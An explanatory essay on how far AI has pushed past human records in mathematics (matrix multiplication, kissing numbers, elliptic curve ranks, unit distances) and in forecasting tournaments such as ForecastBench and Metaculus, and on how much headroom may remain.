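Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on performance, whereas researchers in protein prediction could only estimate the limit set by laboratory error. Many open problems ask for the best object of some kind, such as the arrangement with the most points or the method with the fewest steps. The record is the best object constructed so far, and others can check it directly. Mathematicians also try to prove a bound that no object can beat. The best possible result lies somewhere between the record and this bound, so the gap between them is the most headroom the record could have.

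### Multiplying small matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. The textbook way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven, plus some extra additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again to multiply the blocks themselves, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method.

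Until 2025, nobody had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic scorer selects the best, then found a method with 48, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices by splitting them into 4×4 blocks five times takes 48⁵ multiplications, or about 255 million, instead of 282 million. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025) gave a version without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gave one that works in any number system that allows division by two.

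Any method needs at least 16 multiplications, because the product has 16 independent entries. That bound is too low to show whether 48 is nearly optimal or far from it.

For 3×3 matrices, the record has been 23 multiplications since Laderman's method of 1976. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that no method with integer coefficients uses fewer. The proof works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It covers integer methods because replacing every coefficient with its remainder after division by two turns an integer method into one that works in this arithmetic. Each multiplication in such a method multiplies a sum of entries from the first matrix by a sum of entries from the second. Tomar listed every set of 22 sums from the first matrix that met certain conditions necessary for a 22-multiplication method, counting symmetrical sets once. A computer found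 no way to complete any of the 75,327,600 sets. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the result.

Nobody improved Laderman's integer method in fifty years because no better one exists. Methods that use fractions such as one half might still need fewer multiplications, since the proved lower bound for them is only 19.

### Balls around a ball

The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. It is six for coins on a table and twelve for balls in ordinary space. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026).

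In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the kissing number record from 592 to 593. The 592 record was itself recent, so this was not a long plateau. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) reports that AI agents collaborating on a platform called EinsteinArena have since reached 604. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) lists the proved upper bound as 868, so the 592 arrangement had at most 276 balls of headroom, and AI has added 12. AlphaEvolve's one-ball gain in 2025 did not mean that little room was left.

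Records above dimension 48 were easier to beat because few people had worked on them. Published tables traditionally stopped at 48 and resumed at 64. In 2026, two groups independently provided arrangements for the dimensions in between, and the paper on dimensions 49 to 61 then improved every one with a fairly simple computer search.

### The rank of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rational solutions are those in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. A fixed procedure generates new rational solutions from known ones, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare.

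Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record stood for 18 years, until he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits the curves of rank 30 and 31, posted on 20 and 23 August 2026, to Anthropic's model Claude working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. By mid-October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent solutions that anyone can use to check this.

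Epoch AI included the problem among its tests hoping that an AI would need a useful new idea to solve it. All the new curves instead come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface in a way that yields curves of high rank. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Three of those have rank at least 32, and thousands have rank 30 or 31. The old record therefore stood mainly because searching took so much computation, although Li did contribute something new by finding other surfaces that work.

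Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, told Quanta that he had half expected an unpublished method for reaching any rank to produce a new record every week after August, but no new records followed. The slowdown after rank 32 could mean that the technique is reaching its limit, but it is no evidence that ranks have one.

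### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, and a finer grid can give more. If the spacing is one fifth, points five steps apart along a row or column are one unit apart, and so are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside the grid then has 12 partners, so a large grid has nearly 6*n* pairs.

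Erdős made the spacing finer as the number of points grew and obtained *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same would hold for the best possible arrangement. In 1984, Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper bound that grows as *n*^(4/3). Neither bound improved much over the next four decades.

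In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model, which OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), that δ can be 0.014, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) has since raised that value.

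The construction starts from Erdős's, which uses a square grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that contain more differences of length one. According to Live in the Future's account of Sawin's explanation, taking ever larger pieces of a single richer system only gives Erdős's bound again, so the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at each step. To show that suitable systems exist, it used class field towers, which are well known in algebraic number theory but were not expected to matter for this problem.

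Whether this gain is large depends on the measure. The Decoder reports it as about one percent more pairs for each doubling of the points. At that rate, *n*^1.014 does not overtake the simple 6*n* grid until there are more than 10⁵⁵ points. Erdős asked about the growth rate, whose exponent could rise by at most a third, and 0.014 is about one twenty-fourth of that. But the conjecture ruled out any rise, so mathematicians consider the result major.

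This record lasted even though, according to the Princeton combinatorialist Noga Alon, everyone in the field had thought about the problem. Most experts probably believed the conjecture, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), and people who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a co-author, lists what a human would have needed to disprove it: serious time on the problem, a willingness to work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, the idea of extending Erdős's construction to other number systems, and enough knowledge to do so. Each of these is common enough separately. Something similar happened in Go, where a shared belief kept capable people away from better moves.

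### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. It is the smallest power such that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations. The textbook method takes about *n*³ operations and Strassen's takes about *n*^2.81, so ω is at most 2.81. It cannot be below 2 because the product has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wants the exponent to be two "because it's beautiful."

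Progress on lowering the upper bound for the matrix multiplication exponent had almost stopped by the 2020s. The record was 2.371866 in 2023, 2.371552 in 2024 and 2.371339 in 2025. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered it to 2.371177. They increased the number of adjustable quantities in the calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million, designed a better optimisation procedure, and used AlphaEvolve to refine it. Every improvement for forty years, including theirs, had come from one technique, the laser method.

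Within two months, an OpenAI model using a different approach lowered the upper bound on the exponent, ω, to 2.25, a step about 750 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give a simplified proof in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. It starts from polynomial multiplication, which takes about 2*a* − 1 multiplications for two polynomials with *a* coefficients each. The proof measures how much matrix multiplication this computation can be made to perform. A series of transformations that split large polynomial multiplications into smaller ones shows that this amount is at least *a*^(4/3). It is also at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω), since otherwise matrix multiplication would take fewer multiplications than ω allows. For both bounds to hold as *a* grows, 4/3 can be no larger than 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

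The new ingredient is a rule for adding up the contributions of blocks that share one of their inputs. Doğan and colleagues show in a few lines that applying this rule to a computation Strassen studied in 1987 gives an upper bound of 2.3211 on the matrix multiplication exponent, which already beats every bound from decades of refining the laser method.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster method of multiplying matrices existed, one could use it repeatedly to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than a separately proved minimum. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, and *Three-Block Bounds for the Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph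 Tensors* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) already builds on it.

The result also gives a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for *n*×*n* matrices. For 4×4 matrices that is only 12, less than the 16 from the counting argument, so it does not help determine how close the 48-multiplication method is to optimal.

### What a proved bound can settle

The table compares each record with the bound that mathematicians had proved before AI improved the record, or by late 2026 where AI did not. The last column shows how much of the gap between them AI has closed.

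| Problem | Record before | Record in late 2026 | Proved bound | Interval closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 matrices, integer coefficients | 23 | 23 | 23 | No interval |
| 4×4 matrices | 49 | 48 | 16 (simple argument) | 3% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 604 | 868 | 4% |
| Unit distances, exponent | 1 | At least 1.014 | 1.333 | 4% |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent | 2.371 | 2.25 | 2 | 33% |
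| Rank of elliptic curves | 29 | 32 | None | Unknown |

A record can stand because few people tried to beat it, because searching took a lot of resources, or because it was close to the limit. When the proved bound equals the record, as it does for 3×3 matrices, the record stands because it cannot be beaten. When a wide gap remains between them, any of the three explanations is possible, because the bound may be weak. The exponent of matrix multiplication had a proved lower bound of 2, which left room for an improvement of up to 0.371, but the true headroom was 0.121. The gap was therefore correct as a maximum for the headroom but about three times too large as an estimate.

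AI is also improving the lower bounds. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (September 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 to raise the proved minimum number of multiplications for several small matrix formats. During 2026, researchers raised the minimum for 3×3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 from 19 to 23.

### How often AI beats the record

Most of these cases are well known because the record fell, so they are weak evidence of how often records fall. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many others it had tried without success. OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result also omits the number of failures.

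AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication is a fairer sample. Of the 54 matrix sizes that its developers tested, it improved the record on 14 (26 percent), matched it on 38 (70 percent) and fell short on 2 (4 percent). These are all versions of one problem, but Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested the system on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve suits problems where the goal is to construct an object with a measurable score, so the results don't carry over to mathematics in general.

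The OpenAI project that produced the 9/4 result provides a larger sample. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), the model received about 4,000 research questions, and OpenAI has published 375 groups of related results. That is roughly one group for every eleven questions, though a group may not correspond to a single question. About 42 percent of the main results have machine-checked proofs. The others are less certain, and OpenAI withdrew three unchecked manuscripts in October after finding a sign error.

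The 38 matches are the hardest results to interpret. AlphaEvolve may have matched a record because nothing better exists, or because its search settled on the same solution people had found. Only a proof like Tomar's can show which is true, and nobody has one for most matrix sizes.

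## Forecasting tournaments

Unlike a mathematical record, which anyone can check immediately, a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten. Tournaments address this by asking many people the same questions, scoring every answer and averaging the scores.

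### The Brier score

The usual score comes from Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80 percent chance, and four of them happen. Those four each score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the fifth scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.16. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who knew the outcomes would have scored 0.

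Exaggeration worsens the average score, and a forecaster who had said 100 percent each time would have averaged 0.20. If the true chance of an event is *q* and she forecasts *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She controls only the first term, which is zero when she reports the true chance. The second term depends on the question. It is 0.16 for an event with an 80 percent chance and less than 0.05 for one with a 95 percent chance, so average scores from different tournaments can be compared only if the questions were equally hard.

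Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score. Older tournaments often used it.

### Superforecasters

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament on world affairs. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams and gave some a short training in probability. After each year it named roughly the top 2 percent superforecasters and put them together in teams of about a dozen.

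Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 percent of superforecasters, the top 2 percent of participants, kept the status from one year to the next. Luck alone would have kept about 2 percent of them, so this persistence is good evidence of skill. In the first year, the people who became superforecasters averaged 0.25 on Brier's doubled scale, against 0.37 for everyone else. The difference grew in later years, probably in part because superforecasters worked in strong teams.

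Much of the evidence since 2015 comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, superforecasters have consistently beaten the markets on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. Forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 percent improved their Brier score on that question by only 0.0064. The Fed normally decides eight times a year, so it takes a long run of such successes to demonstrate an advantage.

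Better evidence comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered questions for ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters that drew some of its questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830, better than the market price on the same day, which scored 0.1003. That is an impressive margin over people betting on the answer, but it comes from one sitting and 57 questions.

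Superforecasters have done worse at predicting AI itself. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A well-calibrated forecaster could make one such error, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

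### Looking for a plateau

The IARPA tournament and its successors cover about 15 years. Nobody has put equally hard questions to comparable forecasters throughout that time, so the scores cannot show whether the best humans improved, declined or stayed level. Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts on politics and economics, which ran from 1984 to 2003, does not solve this problem. Those experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, but Tetlock had not selected them for accuracy, so the gap between them and superforecasters reflects selection more than progress over time.

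Economists have a longer record in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions of US output, inflation and unemployment since 1968. The errors shrank in the mid-1980s, when the US economy became steadier, and jumped in 2020 with the pandemic. These changes came mostly from the economy, as expected from the *q*(1 − *q*) term, because calm periods are easier to forecast at any level of skill.

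A fairer measure compares the economists with a naive rule, such as assuming that growth will match its recent average. Suppose the rule misses by 4 points in a volatile decade and the economists miss by 2, while in a calm decade the rule misses by 2 and the economists by 1.8. The economists' errors have shrunk, but their advantage over the rule has also fallen, from 2 points to 0.2. Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico found this pattern in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability* (2006). The advantage of the survey and of the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts over naive rules had fallen sharply since the mid-1980s. Economists had therefore not increased their lead over a simple benchmark in several decades, despite far better data and computers. It is harder to say whether their skill was flat, because a steady economy also gives skilled forecasters less opportunity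 to beat the benchmark.

Election polls come closest to a plateau in accuracy. Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien's *Election polling errors across time and space* (2018) examined more than 30,000 polls from 351 elections between 1942 and 2017 and found that recent errors were within the ordinary range. But polls measure how people say they will vote, and much of the error depends on who agrees to answer, so their accuracy is only loosely related to the judgement that tournaments test.

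Forecasting therefore has no demonstrated human plateau like those in Go or protein structure prediction. The best human forecasters may have performed at the same level for decades, but the evidence consists of a few short-term measurements of superforecasters and some long-term data on other people doing different tasks.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether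 fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or wound at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. On a dataset question, it estimates the difficulty from how other forecasters did. It then compares two forecasters who share no questions through others who overlap with both. In October 2025, the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081 and that of the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was 0.101. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the superforecasters had covered 68 percent of the distance from there to a perfect score of 0, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60 percent. The general public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from a year earlier,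 when it ranked just behind the superforecasters and ahead of every model.

Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its *p*-value against the superforecasters was 0.41, which means that a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear 41 percent of the time if the two were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had *p*-values between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not prove equality, because a small real difference in either direction would be hard to detect with this much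 data.

Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time the institute had seen a model do so. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters in May on dataset questions, where machines have an advantage in looking up figures and computing how often something has happened before. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because many concern novel events. In Dominus's figures for August, Cassi's lead on market questions was 0.0047 Brier points, much smaller than the 0.035-point width of the 95 percent interval for Cassi's own score.

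The institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that the statistical method linking those predictions to newer questions becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that rankings may change as more questions resolve. The intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

### The human baseline and the market price

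Good Judgment objected to the comparison a week after the announcement. The human baseline dates from July 2024, while AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company's usual method has forecasters discuss and revise them. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments, teams consistently outperformed individuals.

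The objection has force, but the benchmark compares AI with the median forecast of 39 people, and combining forecasts cancels many individual errors. Discussion would probably have improved the median, but nobody has measured by how much on these questions. Superforecasters had raised similar doubts when the institute surveyed them earlier in 2026 about when AI would win. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get multiple attempts. With hundreds of entries, the highest-ranked one probably owes part of its position to luck.

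Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench supplies the current price with each market question in its main competition. Bastani and colleagues had themselves found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Because market prices are accurate forecasts, a system can score well by copying them, so a high ranking on these questions need not reflect any forecasting ability.

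Dominus measured how much the market price matters. ForecastBench converts scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √score), where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The institute's models, run without extra tools, scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6.

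Dominus then tested whether each of 527 forecasters had beaten the market, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. Only Cassi (uncorrected *p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (uncorrected *p* = 0.017) looked significantly more accurate, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among the 90 forecasters who were not clearly worse than the market, chance alone would have made about two look better. Dominus still thinks the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters are worth reporting, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

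The test is somewhat stricter than a comparison with the price each forecaster was shown, which is how Dominus describes it. Forecasters saw the price from ten days before the deadline, but the adjusted scores use the price on the deadline. Where both are known, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a forecaster could improve on the price it received and still fail the test. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above Dominus's estimate for copying the older price, though some of them will have been lucky. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for systems that can search the web, since they may be able to find it.

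A new human baseline would answer some of these questions. The institute planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Alexander's 19 November article still relied on the July comparison. Good Judgment expects a repeat to update the comparison without fixing its design, and would prefer an open contest with regular updates and questions from real decision-makers.

### Live contests at Metaculus

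The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the old baseline by running live contests between AI systems and people. Metaculus chooses a team of ten professionals for their record on the site, and they answer some of the same questions as the bots during the same season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method used from January to April 2026. The professionals had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on 198 other questions, then compared the two teams' combined forecasts on 99 shared questions.

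The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to what happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60 percent and the professionals 75 percent, the bots score −22. Converting the average score back into a ratio shows how much less probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score.

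| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval | Bots' typical probability for the true outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89.3% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91.5% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 83.8% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 81.8% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 98.8% |
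| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 | 99.7% |

The professionals' summer lead has a *p*-value of 0.935, so it could easily be chance. The summer interval, estimated from the *p*-value, is wider than the spring one, so the smaller summer gap is no evidence that the bots had moved closer. The summer data would also fit a real lead of several points for either side.

Comparisons between individuals favour the humans more clearly. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. With 274 bots competing, some should have ranked high through luck, which makes the four professionals' result more impressive. The bot team still nearly matched the professional team, possibly because the professionals could read each other's forecasts, so their errors were probably more alike and combining them helped less. Averaging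 has limits for bots too, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Better models and better software around them both contributed to the jump between 2025 and 2026. Metaculus runs bots that share one simple prompt, and the best of these came 2nd in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th in spring 2026, behind bots with more elaborate research procedures. Nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, although Metaculus could not show that model choice made a significant difference. The professionals may have been improving as well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a live human baseline is up to date but no longer measures unaided people.

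Bots and humans also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions each season. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot with a simple prompt ranked 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions in the spring 2026 Cup. A specialised bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans. On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

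### Who predicted the date

In 2024 the statistician Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, how long AI would need to match superforecasters. Silver said at least ten to fifteen years, and Cowen said two to three. They returned to the question in July 2025 in the episode *Nate Silver on Life's Mixed Strategies* (2025). Silver thought his estimate was still about right, and Cowen now said one to two years, so he still expected AI to match superforecasters by about the same date.

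Silver argued that forecasting, unlike a mathematics competition, deals with a world whose inputs keep changing, and pointed out that language models were very bad at poker. Cowen replied that superforecasters were not geniuses and succeeded through good methods and discipline. He guessed that a five-page prompt by five superforecasters would bring the upcoming GPT-5 up to their level. That was probably too optimistic, given how far bots with simple prompts had fallen behind by spring 2026, but his one-to-two-year window opened in July 2026, the month of the institute's announcement.

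In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' adjusted Brier score was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the 0.020 gap with superforecasters in 15 months. Their fitted trend line put parity in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Separate trend lines put parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. The overall date was later than both, probably because different models led on the two kinds of question.

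These dates were accurate to within a few months. AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May and passed them on market questions at the end of June, according to Dominus's reconstruction of the leaderboard. But the market trend partly reflected models copying market prices. The systems that reached parity also used search tools and combined several models, unlike most of the models behind the trend line. The institute had warned that its simple set-up probably understated AI's abilities.

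Extrapolating from Metaculus's results in mid-2025 would have given a different trend line. The bots had just recorded their worst result against the professionals, with a *p*-value of 0.00001, and Metaculus saw no clear trend over four seasons. By the next contest, the gap had nearly disappeared. Four seasons of about a hundred questions each were too noisy to show a gradual improvement, and the bot makers' software changed quickly between contests.

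By July 2026 the two records had come closer together, but forecasts of parity still differed by months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended Metaculus's trend for ordinary AI models and added nine months of progress for specialised software, which put the best systems at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the professionals. At 0.9 points a month, they would close the gap in about six months, around the end of the year. The article noted that the nine-month estimate was itself about nine months old and that some people in the field thought it too small. It also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, which is consistent with parity.

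## How much better than the best humans a forecaster could be

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, but nobody knows how far they can surpass them. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander describes two possible futures. Either people already forecast nearly as well as possible, and AI will level off at or slightly above the human level, or AI will keep improving until it is far ahead. He puts the chance that AI will pull far ahead at about 70 percent.

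### The error that nobody can remove

The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is an event's true chance and *p* is the forecast. No forecaster can remove the first term, the irreducible error. If the true chance is 0.7 and a forecaster says 0.6, her expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A forecast of 0.7 would still average 0.21, so her headroom on this question is only 0.01. Because her error is squared, each equal step toward the true chance improves her score by less than the one before. Moving from 0.6 to 0.65 lowers it by 0.0075, and moving from 0.65 to 0.7 lowers it by 0.0025.

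The true chance of an event depends on what the forecaster is allowed to know. If a coin has landed under someone's hand, the irreducible error is zero for a person who has peeked and 0.25 for everyone else. A ceiling on forecasting therefore means little without a specified set of information, such as all public news up to a certain date.

Nobody can observe the true chance of a one-off event, but an average score over many questions can be split into parts that anyone can calculate. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives a proof of the standard formula, the Murphy decomposition. It groups the forecasts by the probability stated. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, *p*ₖ is the probability stated in that group, *o*ₖ is the share of its events that happened, and *o* is the share that happened overall. Then

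score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² / *N*
- resolution = Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² / *N*
- uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)

Suppose 60 of 200 events happen, so uncertainty is 0.21. One forecaster gives 100 events a 10 percent chance, and 10 of them happen. She gives the other 100 a 50 percent chance, and 50 of them happen. Her reliability term is zero, the best possible, and her resolution is 0.04, so she scores 0.17. A colleague with better information gives 150 events a 10 percent chance, and 15 of them happen. He gives the other 50 a 90 percent chance, and 45 of them happen. His reliability term is also zero, but his resolution is 0.12, so he scores 0.09.

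The first forecaster could study her record for years without finding a mistake, since events happen exactly as often as she says. All of her 0.17 score would look like irreducible error, although almost half of it comes from missing information. So the good calibration superforecasters are known for is no evidence that they are near the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on how far away the outcome is. Suppose a candidate leads by 4 points and the lead drifts at random by about 1 point a week, so the typical drift grows with the square root of the number of weeks. Four weeks before the vote, the typical drift is 2 points, the candidate has about a 98 percent chance of winning, and the irreducible error is 0.02. Thirty-six weeks before the vote, the typical drift is 6 points, the chance of winning is about 75 percent, and the irreducible error is 0.19. Only a forecaster who understood why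 the lead was moving could do better.

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that politics and markets are chaotic, so greater intelligence would not help much. Scott Alexander replied that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but six-day forecasts are good and much better than they were in 1990. Forecasters can also predict broad features of the climate, such as a strong El Niño, six months ahead. Chaos guarantees a limit on forecasting, but it does not show whether people are close to that limit.

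According to Dominus's figures, the last ten days of news before the deadline improved the market price's Brier score on ForecastBench by about 0.008. A better forecaster could have anticipated some of that news, but probably not all of it.

### The case for little headroom

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think that irreducible error is high in forecasting and that people are already close to it.

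In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) returned to the prediction. They do not regard irreducible error as fixed, because better polling and training in how to use the data both improve forecasts. A chess engine wins by examining far more positions than a person can, but they argue that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so a trained team with ordinary software can extract almost all the useful information from the available evidence.

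Alexander objected that evolution never selected humans for good Brier scores, so we have no reason to think people forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misreads them, since they attribute human ability to tools and training rather than biology.

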